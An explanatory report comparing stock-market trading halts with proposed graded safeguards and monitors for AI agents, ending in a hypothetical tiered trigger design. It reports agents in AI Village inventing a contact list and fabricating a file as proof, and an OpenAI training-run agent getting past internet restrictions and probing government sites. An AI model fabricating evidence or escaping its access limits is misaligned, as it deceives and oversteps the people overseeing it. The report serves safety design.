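In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees US markets, asked whether enough single-stock pauses should trigger a market-wide halt. The Working Group found that it couldn't answer this from the events of March 2020, because so few pauses came before the market-wide halts. It didn't rule out that many pauses might come first in a future event.

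About 34 securities paused on an average day in early 2020, so a market-wide halt triggered by a simple count of pauses would need a threshold well above that number, and small Tier 2 stocks would dominate the count. The halt would also stop trading in every sound stock because many others had paused, even if the pauses were working. A true backup would have to detect that the pauses were failing, for example when large stocks reopen and pause again several times in a row.

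### Halts outside the United States in 2026

South Korea comes closer to a graded response because it has a step before the market-wide halt. When share-index futures fall far enough, the exchange suspends program trading (orders that computers place in bulk) for five minutes, which traders call a sidecar. A market-wide halt follows if the main index, the KOSPI, stays at least 8% down for one minute. Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026) gives the later thresholds as 15% and 20%. The first two halts each last 20 minutes and are followed by a 10-minute auction, and the third closes the market for the day.

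On 7 July 2026, the sidecar began at 10:23 a.m. and the halt at 1:51 p.m., according to India Infoline's *Kospi Plunges Over 8%, Triggers Circuit Breaker as South Korean Markets Reel* (2026). The sidecar, the narrower measure, had plenty of time to take effect, but the market kept falling. The halt had its own trigger and would have happened without the sidecar.

That was the sixth KOSPI halt of 2026 and only the twelfth ever. The exchange halted the market again on 28 and 29 July, at least the eighth time according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). The halts may be frequent partly because a few chip makers carry so much weight in the index. On 28 July, Samsung Electronics fell 9.5% and SK hynix 11%, and the KOSPI was down 8.04% when the halt triggered. If two stocks made up half of an index, a 16% fall in both would stop the whole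 market even if no other price had moved. In that case, single-stock pauses would be more selective.

South Korea has separate market-wide halts for its two markets, KOSPI and KOSDAQ. On 28 July, the exchange halted KOSPI but not the smaller KOSDAQ, which was down 6.5%. On 15 October, both fell more than 8% and were halted, according to UA.News' *South Korea halts trading after KOSPI falls more than 8%* (2026), which cites another outlet. The article adds that US funds holding Korean shares may keep trading during a halt in Seoul, and their prices may drift from the value of those shares. This is the SPY problem on a larger scale.

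Thailand halted trading in shares and futures together on 4 March 2026. The Nation Thailand's *SET triggers circuit breaker after 8.01% plunge* (2026) reports that the main index fell 8.01% and trading stopped from 12:18 p.m. until the morning session was due to end at 12:30. MGR Online's *ตลท.สั่งหยุดการซื้อขายหลักทรัพย์ชั่วคราวก่อนปิดตลาดภาคเช้า หลังหุ้นไทยร่วง 117 จุด* (2026) reports that the exchange halted index futures, index options and single-stock futures at the same time. The exchange also asked its members to suspend program trading for the rest of the day once the market reopened, so the narrower restriction came after the halt, not before it.

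Brazil's halt on 26 October 2026 raised doubts about the order of the stages. The exchange, B3, stops trading for 30 minutes when its main index falls 10%, for an hour if the fall reaches 15% after reopening, and for as long as it chooses if it reaches 20%. After a presidential election result that surprised investors, orders placed before the opening implied a fall of more than 20%. B3 announced a 30-minute halt before trading began, according to Exame's *B3 acionou circuit breaker na pré-abertura com Ibovespa indicando queda* (2026).

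The index then reopened more than 17% down, past the second threshold, and trading continued. B3 told Exame that only a fall of 20% would cause another halt. The index reached a low of −17.3% and closed 13.9% down, according to Exame's *Ibovespa fecha em baixa de 13,9%, maior queda diária em 6 anos* (2026). A fast fall in grid frequency can also cross several load-shedding thresholds in quick succession, but the blocks still disconnect one after another. B3 instead combined the stages into one short halt, and traders learned only during the session which threshold came next.

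## Do halt thresholds change behaviour as they come near?

Traders know the halt thresholds and can act before prices reach them, whereas a short circuit draws the same current wherever engineers set the relay. Traders may sell faster as a price nears a halt threshold, a tendency called the magnet effect. If this effect is strong, a halt meant to slow a fall in prices can help cause one.

### The argument, premise by premise

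1. Traders know the threshold and can see how far the market is from it. US data feeds send subscribers the three S&P 500 values before trading opens each morning.
2. A halt is costly to some traders because they can't sell while it lasts, whatever news arrives.
3. Those traders therefore sell earlier than they otherwise would.
4. Too few buyers step in at the current price, so the early sales push it down.
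5. The lower price makes a halt more likely, which gives other traders a reason to sell.

The argument that traders rush to sell near a threshold is right that US thresholds are public, but it is weaker on how much a halt harms traders and how scarce buyers are. A trader who loses access to the market for 15 minutes has much less reason to hurry than one who loses it for the rest of the day. Some investors may see a price near the threshold as a bargain, and some sellers may prefer to wait for the reopening auction. The threshold would then slow the fall, which researchers call a cooling-off effect.

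A halt may also stop selling that would have happened anyway. In *Circuit breakers and market runs*, Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024) describe halts as the standard tool against downward spirals that resemble bank runs, but poorly understood.

### A model of who sells early

Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) show in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* that a magnet effect can arise without panic. Their model follows one stock through one trading day, with two investors who disagree about its value. In their main example, the optimist is right and owns 90% of the wealth, while the pessimist values the stock 2% lower. The optimist borrows from the pessimist to buy more stock than he could with his own money. If the stock falls 5% below its opening price, the market closes for the rest of the day.

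Without a halt, the price is the average of the two valuations weighted by wealth, which at the opening is about 0.2% below the optimist's. While the market is open, the optimist can carry this debt safely because he can adjust his holding at any moment. Once it closes he can't, and a large enough fall in the stock's value would leave him with debts larger than his assets, so he has to repay all his loans by the time it closes. The pessimist has to buy the stock the optimist sells, and will do so only at his own lower valuation. The price at closure therefore depends only on the pessimist's valuation, however little wealth he has.

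Both investors can foresee this, so the price starts moving towards the pessimist's valuation before it reaches the threshold. The optimist sells early, cutting his holding as volatility rises. A quarter of the way through the day, volatility at the threshold is 6% a day, compared with a peak of about 3.2% without a halt. Three-quarters of the way through, it is 4.5%, because a halt would lock investors in for less time.

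Higher volatility makes the price more likely to reach the threshold. If the price follows a simple random walk and the threshold is 1% away, the chance of reaching it within half an hour is about 26% at a daily volatility of 3.2% and 42% at 4.5%. Chen and colleagues define the magnet effect as this kind of difference between a market with a halt and the same market without one. A regulator who chose a threshold using price records from before the halt existed would underestimate how often the halt would trigger.

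In a version of the model where the pessimist's opinion changes with the news, the halt also makes daily price ranges above 6% rarer, which could spare some investors from forced sales. Ranges between 4.5% and 6% become more common. The paper's published version (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, Journal of Finance, 2024) concludes that a halt can raise or lower investors' overall welfare.

Two assumptions make the effect large. The first is that the market stays closed until the end of the day, as it would after a 20% fall in the United States. A 15-minute halt should have a much weaker effect. The second is that investors have almost no safe assets apart from loans to each other. If the model includes enough safe assets and a wealthy enough optimist, the optimist can hold all the stock without borrowing, and the halt may even raise the price.

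### Thresholds close together: 1997 and 2016

On 27 October 1997, the US halt thresholds were falls of 350 and 550 points in the Dow. Those falls were about 5.4% and 8.5% of the index when the exchanges proposed them, but only 4.5% and 7.1% by October because the Dow had risen. The thresholds had gone out of date, as relay settings do when a network grows.

The Dow reached the first threshold at 2:36 p.m., and trading stopped for 30 minutes. After it resumed, the Dow fell another 200 points in 24 minutes and reached the second threshold at 3:30 p.m., which closed the market for the day. The Dow had taken just over five hours to fall the first 350 points, an average of 1.1 points a minute, but it fell the next 200 at an average of 8.3 points a minute.

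A magnet effect would produce that pattern, but so would selling that was already accelerating before the halt, or orders that built up during it. The MWCB Working Group reports that, at the time, it was believed that the low thresholds, the small gap between them and the prospect of early closure may have added to the selling. Securities and Exchange Commission staff found little sign of the shortage of buyers that would have justified a halt. The market stabilised the next day.

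China's version had an even smaller gap between thresholds. From January 2016, a 5% fall in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index reached both thresholds, hitting the second seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it reached both again, in a session that lasted about 30 minutes. The authorities suspended the rule that day.

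Thresholds this close would often trigger one after the other even if traders ignored them. The table gives the chance that an index following a random walk, after reopening at the first threshold, falls through the second within a full day of trading.

| Gap between thresholds | Daily volatility 3% | Daily volatility 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points (China, 2016) | 50% | 69% |
| 6 points (United States today) | 5% | 23% |

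The second Chinese halt is therefore weak evidence of a magnet effect by itself. The speed of the fall is stronger evidence, because even at a daily volatility of 5%, a random walk would fall two percentage points within seven minutes only about once in 50 times. Something made the reopened market fall unusually fast, but the data can't distinguish a rush to sell before the 7% threshold from selling that had built up during the halt.

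### What March 2020 can and can't show

In 2016 an advisory subcommittee on US market structure cited the Chinese experience and suggested raising the first US threshold from 7% to 10%. The Working Group rejected the idea after the four halts of March 2020. It argued that if the 7% or 13% threshold had attracted prices, the index would have settled near one of them, but the lows on the four days were scattered. The fifth row of the table shows the only other day on which the index fell at least 6% between the start of single-stock price bands in 2013 and the 2021 report.

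| Date in March 2020 | Trading before the halt | Lowest point | Distance from the next threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 4 min 13 s | −8.01% | 4.99 points |
| 12 March | 5 min 44 s | −9.58% | 3.42 points |
| 16 March | 1 s | −12.18% | 0.82 points |
| 18 March | 3 h 26 min | −9.83% | 3.17 points |
| 11 March | No halt | −6.07% | 0.93 points |

This inference is weak because the magnet effect concerns how prices behave as they approach a threshold, and the lows came after the halts. A 7% halt can happen only once a day, so the 7% threshold could no longer produce this effect after trading resumed.

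The index's low on 16 March came within a point of the 13% threshold, but it is probably weak evidence of how that threshold affects trading. The Working Group's timeline shows the index recovering during the day and falling again in the final 35 minutes, so the low probably came after 3:25 p.m., when a 13% fall no longer stops trading.

Three of the halts also came within six minutes of the opening, after bad news overnight, which left little time for a rush towards the threshold. Only the 18 March halt had a long approach, and 11 March was the only near miss. Four of the five falls that reached 6% went on to 7%, but this is weak evidence of a magnet effect, because four or more would do so about 19% of the time if each had an even chance. Nobody can observe how far the index would have fallen on those days without the thresholds.

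The report's data on available shares are better evidence against a magnet effect than the lows are. From 12:50 to 12:55 p.m. on 18 March, just before the halt, the number of shares available at the best prices was close to January's level for most groups of securities. A rush of sellers with few buyers should have reduced that number. This evidence comes from only one afternoon, and the Working Group draws no conclusion about the 20% threshold, which has never been triggered.

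### Studies of the approach to a threshold

The World Federation of Exchanges, an industry body, studied detailed trade and quote data from the same four halts. It found that traders tended to be less aggressive just before each halt, and that selling pressure eased afterwards. It also compared the smallest companies in the S&P 500 with those just outside it and found no significant difference. Because the halts stopped trading in both groups, this comparison can only show whether index membership matters, not what the halts did.

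The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy saw the opposite in the same events, with falls that appeared to accelerate towards 7%. On the first three days, much of this acceleration may only be the index adjusting to overnight news as its stocks opened.

*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* compares changes in affected stocks with changes in a comparison group (difference-in-differences). It finds that volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices rose immediately after trading resumed, but so did trading volume, including purchases of the stocks that had fallen most. It concludes that the halts helped stabilise the market. These results concern reopening, so they don't show whether traders rushed to sell before the halts.

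The published version of the Chen model includes a test that doesn't depend on the four halts. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, an article from MIT's business school, reports that the researchers used trading records for S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020 to measure how far the market was from the nearest threshold. As the distance shrank, volatility rose at an accelerating rate, trading volume increased and sharp falls became more likely than sharp rises.

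This matches the model, but a market close to a threshold has already fallen a long way, and large falls tend to bring volatility with or without a halt. The US rules offer a way to separate the effect of the threshold from the effect of the fall. At 3:00 p.m., a market that is down 5% is two points from a halt. At 3:30 p.m. it is 15 points from one, because only the 20% threshold still applies. If being near a threshold adds to volatility, a market down 5% should be more volatile at 3:00 than at 3:30, by more than other differences between the two times can explain.

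Research on price limits for individual stocks and futures is just as divided. These limits, which many exchanges use, bar trades beyond a set percentage from the previous close but allow trading to continue at the limit. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) cites one study that found a magnet effect in Korean shares and another that found prices tending to reverse in US Treasury bond futures. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) argues that price limits have a calming effect in China, where the market-wide halt failed.

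### Spacing, secrecy and chance

Load-shedding blocks must be spaced far enough apart for each to act before the frequency reaches the next. Halt thresholds need that space plus an allowance for any selling that the next threshold provokes. Existing studies don't give a reliable figure for this allowance, but it should be larger when the next halt would be longer. When trading resumed after the first halt in 1997 and 2016, the next threshold was two or three percentage points away and would end trading for the day. In March 2020, the next threshold was about six points beyond the first and would have stopped trading for another 15 minutes. Either the wider gap or the shorter halt could explain the calmer trading in 2020.

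Wider spacing is the simplest remedy. Chen told Vereckey that thresholds should be proportional to a market's normal volatility, so China needed wider ones than the United States. But a wide first threshold lets large falls happen without a halt, as the 10% threshold did in the flash crash of 2010.

Keeping halt thresholds secret would stop traders from selling just before the market reaches a known level. But the first halt would reveal the threshold, so the exchange would have to keep changing it, and anyone who learnt it early could profit. Futures and options exchanges would also need to know it, because they have to halt at the same time. Traders would still know that a halt was possible, and some who now wait until the market is down 6% might sell at 4%.

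An exchange could instead publish a range and draw the threshold at random each day. Suppose the threshold were equally likely to be anywhere from 6% to 8%. With the market down 6%, a further fall of 0.1 points would have a 5% chance of causing a halt. At 7% the chance would be 10%, and at 7.9% a halt would be certain, so the top of the range would become a visible threshold. The exchange could avoid this by keeping the chance at 5% for every further 0.1 points, but then a market that kept falling would have about a 13% chance of being down 10% before trading stopped.

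Randomness may be easier to accept at the end of a halt. An uncertain reopening time makes it harder to plan an order for the last moment, but traders still have as much reason to sell before the halt begins. *Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange* (2014) uses variation in the length of the auction that follows a single-stock halt to estimate its effect on later trading.

A halt could also depend on something other than the size of the fall. In the model in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, basing the halt on volatility weakens the magnet effect. Chen likewise recommends looking for direct evidence of disorderly trading, and saw no obvious signs of it as the market neared the threshold in March 2020. But traders can calculate volatility too, and a rush to sell raises it. Human judgement of disorder would be harder to anticipate, but slower and less consistent than a published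 number.

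## What graded safeguards exist or have been proposed for AI agents?

Stock exchanges have had decades to adjust their trading halts. For AI agents, the main graded safeguard in use comes from ordinary software, and most safeguards that go beyond it are still proposals.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, describes an AI agent as a language model working in a loop. The model plans its next step, acts through its tools, observes the result, and repeats. The software around the model turns its output into actions, so a safeguard can be placed in that software, between the model and its tools.

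In a multi-agent workflow, several agents share a job, and one agent's actions can change what another does or knows. The agents may exchange messages or read and write the same files. A safeguard trigger is the measured condition that makes a safeguard act, such as an agent making more than a set number of tool calls in a minute. The trigger level is the scope at which the safeguard acts.

Few companies need the wider levels yet. The firms Reid and colleagues consulted, which included online marketplaces, insurers and start-ups, seldom connected agents to one another on purpose, so there is little experience of how a wide trigger would behave.

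### Software circuit breakers

A software circuit breaker sits between a program and a service that the program calls over a network. It has three states:

- Closed: calls pass through, and the breaker counts how many fail.
- Open: after too many failures, the breaker rejects every call immediately, without contacting the service, for a set time such as 30 seconds.
- Half-open: when that time is up, the breaker lets a few test calls through. It closes if they succeed and opens again if they fail.

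The half-open state does the same job as a recloser on an overhead power line, which restores the supply to check whether the fault has gone.

The breaker's main purpose is to prevent a retry storm. Suppose a service can handle 1,000 calls a second and normally receives 800. If it freezes for a few seconds and each caller tries four times before giving up, it receives 3,200 calls a second. When it recovers, it has a queue of old calls, many of which the callers have abandoned, and new ones arrive faster than it can answer them. It can stay overloaded long after the fault has gone. A breaker in each calling program stops the retries, which gives the queue time to clear.

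Retries also multiply along a chain of agents. If a job passes through three agents before reaching a tool, and each agent tries its call up to four times, a single request can cause 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 calls to the tool.

A breaker that is too sensitive causes outages of its own. Suppose 5% of calls fail at random in normal operation, and the breaker opens when three of the last 20 have failed. About 7.5% of groups of 20 calls contain three or more failures, so the breaker would keep opening on a healthy service. Raising the threshold to ten would prevent almost all of these false openings, but the breaker would then need ten failures to detect a real outage.

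If many users share the breaker, one customer can cause a false trip that cuts off all of them. For example, if a fifth of all calls come from a customer whose requests are malformed, the shared breaker opens and also blocks the four-fifths that were working. A separate breaker for each customer would block only the malformed requests, which is selectivity in the electrical sense.

For agents, the bigger limitation is that the breaker counts failed calls rather than harmful ones. If an agent deletes the wrong files, the call succeeds and the breaker stays closed.

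Reid and colleagues describe a case of this kind from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. In mid-2025, one agent invented a list of 93 contacts. Another, asked to look it up, created an empty file with the list's name, and the rest treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for it over four days, each spending more than eight hours, before a person stopped them. A time limit on each task would have ended the search sooner, but it couldn't have shown that the list didn't exist.

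### Slowing agents down before stopping them

Two other proposals add stages between normal operation and a full stop. In the Google DeepMind paper *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that artificial general intelligence, a system able to do any task people routinely do, may first emerge from groups of agents with complementary skills. They propose keeping such agents in a controlled market where the agents trade services under rules an operator can enforce. In *MI9*, Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025), most of them at the bank Barclays, describe software that monitors agents as they run and restricts them in steps.

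| | Tomašev and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Reid and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes between levels | How much of the market the measure covers | How tightly the measure restricts an agent | How many organisations have to cooperate |
| Thresholds | What to measure, but no values | Example values for three types of bank agent | What to limit, but no values |
| Delays | None | One example, 60 s for a manager's approval | Recommended for transactions, but no lengths |
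| Order between levels | Local to system-wide, with no rule for when to widen | Termination only after milder measures fail | None |
| Tests | Calls for trials, starting with narrow uses | 1,033 simulated scenarios | None of its own |

In the DeepMind proposal, the mildest response raises the cost of each transaction for agents that act unusually fast, or limits how often they can call other services. The widest response pauses all non-essential agent activity. The triggers include a rapid rise in transactions between agents, one group taking an abnormal share of resources, and a surge in new tools.

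Tomašev and colleagues also suggest a tiny tax on every interaction between agents, though they acknowledge it has drawbacks. At a hundredth of a cent per interaction, an agent that acts once a minute would pay about 14 cents a day, and one that acts 1,000 times a second would pay $8,640 a day. The tax would therefore discourage very frequent activity without setting a threshold that agents could anticipate, but it would not prevent harm that takes only one action.

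Before non-essential activity can be paused, someone has to decide what is essential, and it is easy to get that decision wrong. In 2019, Britain's load-shedding scheme disconnected feeders that supplied two hospitals.

The DeepMind paper describes a separate set of controls for a sudden jump in what the agents can do together. Barriers between parts of the market would operate all the time. For example, an agent that runs code could reach one that holds data only through a monitored gateway. An agent that took too much computing power or created new agents too quickly would trigger automatic quarantine. In an emergency, the operator could disable whole classes of tools, such as those that let agents modify themselves.

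### Restricting one agent in steps

MI9 grades its response mainly by severity. It has four levels of containment:

1. Monitoring: the agent keeps working, but the system records more of its activity and asks a person to approve high-risk decisions.
2. Planning intervention: the agent can finish its current task but can't make new plans or change its goals until someone has reviewed it.
3. Tool restriction: the agent loses some types of tool, or gets read-only versions of them.
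4. Isolation: the agent runs in a controlled environment where its tools return realistic replies but have no outside effect.

The level of response depends on the violation and the agent's risk tier. To find the tier, an organisation scores the agent from 0 to 3 on each of twelve abilities, such as setting its own goals or keeping memories between sessions, and divides the total by 36 to get an index. An agent that scores 27 has an index of 0.75, which puts it in the third of four tiers. One more point moves it to the top tier, where the same violation brings a stricter response.

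The index measures what an agent can do but not what is at stake, so Wang and colleagues add scores for context, such as whether the possible loss is below $10,000 or above $100,000. They let each organisation decide how to combine these scores with the index.

In one example for a top-tier trading agent, monitoring begins when the agent deviates from its strategy by more than two standard deviations. The agent loses access to tools if it tries to trade something it isn't authorised to trade, and it is isolated if its position exceeds 150% of its limit. These triggers depend on three different measurements, so an agent could be isolated without meeting the condition for tool restriction. Load-shedding blocks in a power grid trip in sequence because they all depend on the same measurement, frequency.

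The monitoring threshold could also produce many false alarms. If a sound agent's behaviour were normally distributed around its strategy, about 4.6% of checks would exceed two standard deviations by chance. Independent checks every minute of a 6.5-hour trading day would then produce about 18 alerts from one agent. A person might soon approve them without looking. Reid and colleagues suggest limiting each reviewer's workload and, if the limit is exceeded, slowing the system, pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers.

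MI9 can also enforce rules about the order and timing of actions. In one example, a manager must approve a bank transfer within 60 seconds of the agent's request, or the system may record a violation. The rule prevents a wrong transfer only if the payment tool holds the money until the approval arrives.

### Why a sudden stop can do harm

Wang and colleagues warn that abruptly terminating an agent can corrupt its state, leave critical tasks unfinished or disable the oversight of other agents. If a trading agent stops between two trades, the bank may hold a position without the trade meant to offset its risk. If a risk-monitoring agent stops, a whole trading desk may lose its supervision. MI9 therefore reserves termination for critical violations that milder containment has failed to control. Of the three proposals, this rule is the closest to backup protection, but it doesn't specify how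 long to wait before deciding that containment has failed.

The milder levels may not avoid the problem either. If the trading agent is isolated between the two trades, its second order goes to a simulated market and the real position stays exposed. Restricting the agent to read-only tools would also leave the position exposed. Of the levels that restrict the agent, only planning intervention explicitly lets it finish its current task, so a milder level in MI9 doesn't always do less harm.

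Stopping one agent may not stop the work it has handed out. Reid and colleagues recommend that shutting down a supervising agent should automatically shut down the agents it has started. They also recommend limiting how long each agent can run and how many can run at once. The time limit is a backup that stops an agent even if it never receives the shutdown message. Tomašev and colleagues add that the market needs a record of all delegated work and a safe way to resume if the stop turns out to be unnecessary.

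Changes to permissions also need to reach agents promptly. In one of the Gradient Institute's examples, a company authorises a purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then cuts the limit to $10,000 during a negotiation lasting several days. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit, and the seller can hold the company to it. Rechecking authority at every sensitive action would prevent this. OWASP, a software security organisation, includes this control in its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. The safeguard acts on a single tool call and doesn't interrupt the rest of the negotiation.

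### Who can order a stop

Reid and colleagues sort controls by who governs the agents. Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent and can stop any of them. Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules, so the operator of a shared marketplace may be able to limit or suspend all their agents. In open environments, no authority covers everyone, and each organisation can restrict only its own agents.

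These tiers don't form a sequence of responses. An organisation is in the federated tier because it has chosen to deploy agents there, not because its own controls have failed. Its internal limits still apply, but the framework doesn't specify whether they should act before the marketplace's limits.

The federated tier has the closest equivalent to a market-wide halt. When the agents' combined use of a shared resource passes a threshold, the operator would first limit their rate of use and, in the most severe cases, pause the whole system. A similar halt would cover surges that no single agent causes, where restricting any one agent would make almost no difference. For example, thousands of shopping agents might switch to the cheapest energy supplier at once, push up its price, and then all move to the next one.

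The Gradient Institute wants operators to keep the trigger conditions for shared resources secret so that agents can't exploit them, and Tomašev and colleagues would hide the market's monitoring from its participants. Secrecy makes grading harder, because a company can't set its own limits to act before the marketplace's if it doesn't know what those are. Grid companies, by contrast, share their settings. National Grid, for example, requires companies to tell their neighbours about changed settings.

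In open environments, a company can cap how often its agents act and call tools and how many resources they use in total, though Reid and colleagues note that choosing the caps isn't easy. No halt yet works across several platforms. No single operator can stop a failure that spreads through shared tools and registries, and no standards body has brought the operators together to agree on a method. It is also unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it stopped other operators' agents. US exchanges avoid that problem because they all operate under the same halt rules.

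### What the tests measured

Of the three, only the MI9 study includes a test, which was entirely simulated. A Gemini language model wrote 1,033 scenarios, mostly about pharmaceutical companies, finance and chip manufacturing, and 362 of them involved no attack. Another Gemini model generated the logs for each monitoring system, and a third run scored them. The comparison systems combined a rule-checking program with one of two existing monitoring tools, OpenTelemetry and LangSmith.

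| | MI9 | OpenTelemetry | LangSmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations detected | 99.8% | 94.0% | 68.5% |
| Violations with an early warning | 67% | 34% | 11% |
| Attempted violations blocked | 58% | 12% | 2% |

The last row matters most because a safeguard has to stop harm as well as detect it. Even in simulation, a system that detected nearly all attempts failed to stop about four in ten of them.

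The comparison also favoured MI9 because the scenarios followed its own format for recording events, including changes of goal and the use of memory, which the other systems didn't receive. The test didn't measure the damage that containment itself can do, so it provides no evidence that gradual restriction is safer than abrupt termination. Wang and colleagues say that MI9 still needs trials with live agents and against attackers who target the safeguards.

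In one respect, MI9 reverses the usual bias of line protection by favouring security over dependability. If records of an agent's actions arrive too late, it may miss a violation but won't report a false one. Its developers argue that stopping legitimate work by mistake is often worse than occasionally missing a violation of the rules on sequence and timing. That is sensible for minor violations but harder to justify for a large, irreversible payment.

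Layered safeguards for agents, like duplicated relays, have to fail independently, and Tomašev and colleagues argue for layering on that condition. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If models do the monitoring at every level, a wide safeguard may miss what the narrow one missed. MI9 partly avoids this because its detection relies on fixed rules and statistics instead of a model's judgement.

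### OpenAI's pauses in September 2026

On 20 September 2026, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got past a restriction on its internet access, and the company stopped that run, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). By 25 September, OpenAI had said it would also "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models.

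This looks like a local trip followed by a wide one, but the wide pause seems more likely to have been a precaution against a shared flaw than a backup in the electrical sense. A backup relay trips because the fault is still there, and nothing in the press accounts suggests that stopping the first run had failed. If other runs relied on the same restriction, though, their agents might have got past it too. OpenAI could in principle have paused only the runs with that restriction, but the accounts don't mention this intermediate step.

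AP instead links the wide pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents probed US government websites. If that is right, the pause was a response to a pattern of incidents, not an escalation from one training run.

The wide pause also covered evaluations that use tools, which a developer normally needs to test new safeguards. A company that stops all such work may therefore have to exempt some tightly controlled tests to judge whether restarting is safe.

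OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. Unlike a Level 1 market-wide halt, which lasts 15 minutes, this pause has no fixed length, and its end depends on the company's own judgement. On 28 September, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said that the company had also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

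## How would triggers for AI agents be graded from one task to an ecosystem?

No standard specifies how to grade AI agent safeguards from a single tool call up to a whole ecosystem. The hypothetical design below applies the electrical rules to agents. Its thresholds and delays are assumptions, chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

Suppose an agent in a company's purchasing workflow picks up a false bank account number and passes it to other agents, which use it and pass it on. A monitor that checks messages between agents flags the number because it doesn't match the supplier's records. Reid and colleagues recommend such checks at each handoff, using either fixed rules on format and range or a separate model that looks for implausible results.

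### Six trigger levels

| Level | Measured quantity | Threshold | Delay | Action | Reset condition | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call | Permission for the call | Any call outside it | None | Refuse the call | The next call gets a fresh check | Owner of the tool |
| Task | Failed calls in a row, and total running time | 3 failures or 30 minutes | None | End the task | A person restarts it | Person who set the task |
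| Agent | Flagged messages from one agent | 1 message | 5 s | Hold its messages, then stop it | It passes a test task | Team that runs the agent |
| Workflow | Agents still sending flagged messages | 1 agent | 27 s, or 7 s without a blocking signal | Hold all handoffs and stop the workflow | Every handoff has a recorded outcome | Workflow manager |
| Organisation | Workflows still sending flagged messages | 2 workflows | 49 s | Withdraw shared credentials | Workflows return one at a time | Duty incident manager |
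| Ecosystem | Organisations reporting the same error | 2 organisations | 71 s | Pause non-essential activity | Operators have identified and contained the error | Operator of the shared platform |

The tool-call and task triggers need no delay because the next call can't go out until the check has finished. The limit of three failures resembles one in *MANTA* (2026), a system of cooperating agents, where an agent loses the use of tools for that stage after the same tool fails three times in a row, or twice in a row for a search tool. The other agents carry on, so only that agent's contribution is lost.

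A trigger's scope depends on where it is placed. *HiveMind* (2026) puts a software circuit breaker in a proxy that many agents share, so a single failing service can affect a whole workflow or company. The breaker opens when half the requests fail and waits 10 s before sending a test request.

Triggers from the agent level upwards all respond to flagged messages, so engineers can grade them by time. *Intelligence Entropy Principle and the ADE Stability Engineering Framework* (2026) proposes layers of agent breakers that operate independently. If one layer misses a fault, another may still catch it, but nothing ensures that the narrowest layer acts first.

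Flagged messages won't reveal every problem. *The Law of Stop* (2026), on the legal side of halting AI systems, describes an assistant that drifts from its task through reasonable steps, none of which justifies a stop. Single-stock price bands have the same weakness, since a price that falls slowly enough never reaches them. The task level therefore also limits total running time.

The same work describes a stop that fails because the person best placed to act lacks the necessary permissions. Each owner in the table therefore needs permission to carry out the action and to reset the trigger, including at night and at weekends.

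### A grading margin for agents

The workflow trigger has to wait long enough for the agent trigger to finish, and the margin between them has the same parts as the margin between two relays.

| Part of the margin | Assumed time |
|---|---|
| Timing errors in the two triggers | 2 × 2 = 4 s |
| Time for the agent to stop | 10 s |
| Period in which the workflow trigger can't recall its order | 3 s |
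| Safety margin | 5 s |
| Total | 22 s |

If the agent trigger detects the false number after 5 s, the workflow trigger must wait until 5 + 22 = 27 s. In the worst case, the agent trigger acts 2 s late, at 7 s, and the agent stops at 17 s, while the workflow trigger runs 2 s early and would act at 25 s. The workflow trigger can cancel its order only until 3 s before it acts, which is 22 s. The agent therefore stops 5 s before that deadline, which is the intended safety margin.

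Suppose each agent that receives the false number passes it to three new agents 8 s later. At 24 s, 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 agents have it, and no more receive it before the workflow trigger acts at 27 s. If the workflow has only 13 agents, the error may already have spread beyond it.

| Level | Delay | Agents holding the error if no narrower trigger works |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 5 s | 1 |
| Workflow | 27 s | 40 |
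| Organisation | 49 s | 1,093 |
| Ecosystem | 71 s | 9,841 |

The last two rows assume that stopping a workflow or an organisation also takes only 10 s, which is optimistic.

Because the error spreads this quickly, the agent trigger should first hold the agent's outgoing messages, which has to take less than 3 s. If the trigger only ordered the agent to stop, the agent could run until 15 s, but it would pass the number on at 8 s. The three recipients would also pass it on before their own triggers could stop them, so the error would spread even though every trigger worked as set.

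Assuming that each agent always passes the error to three others is a simplification. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models error cascades with a probability that an agent adopts a falsehood from another's output. If that probability were one half, each agent would pass the error to 1.5 others on average. About 8 agents would hold it at 27 s and about 75 at 71 s, instead of the 9,841 reached with constant spread. If the probability were below one third, the error would tend to die out. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) likewise allows for errors that shrink, persist or grow along a chain of agents. A company would have to measure the rate in its own workflows before choosing delays.

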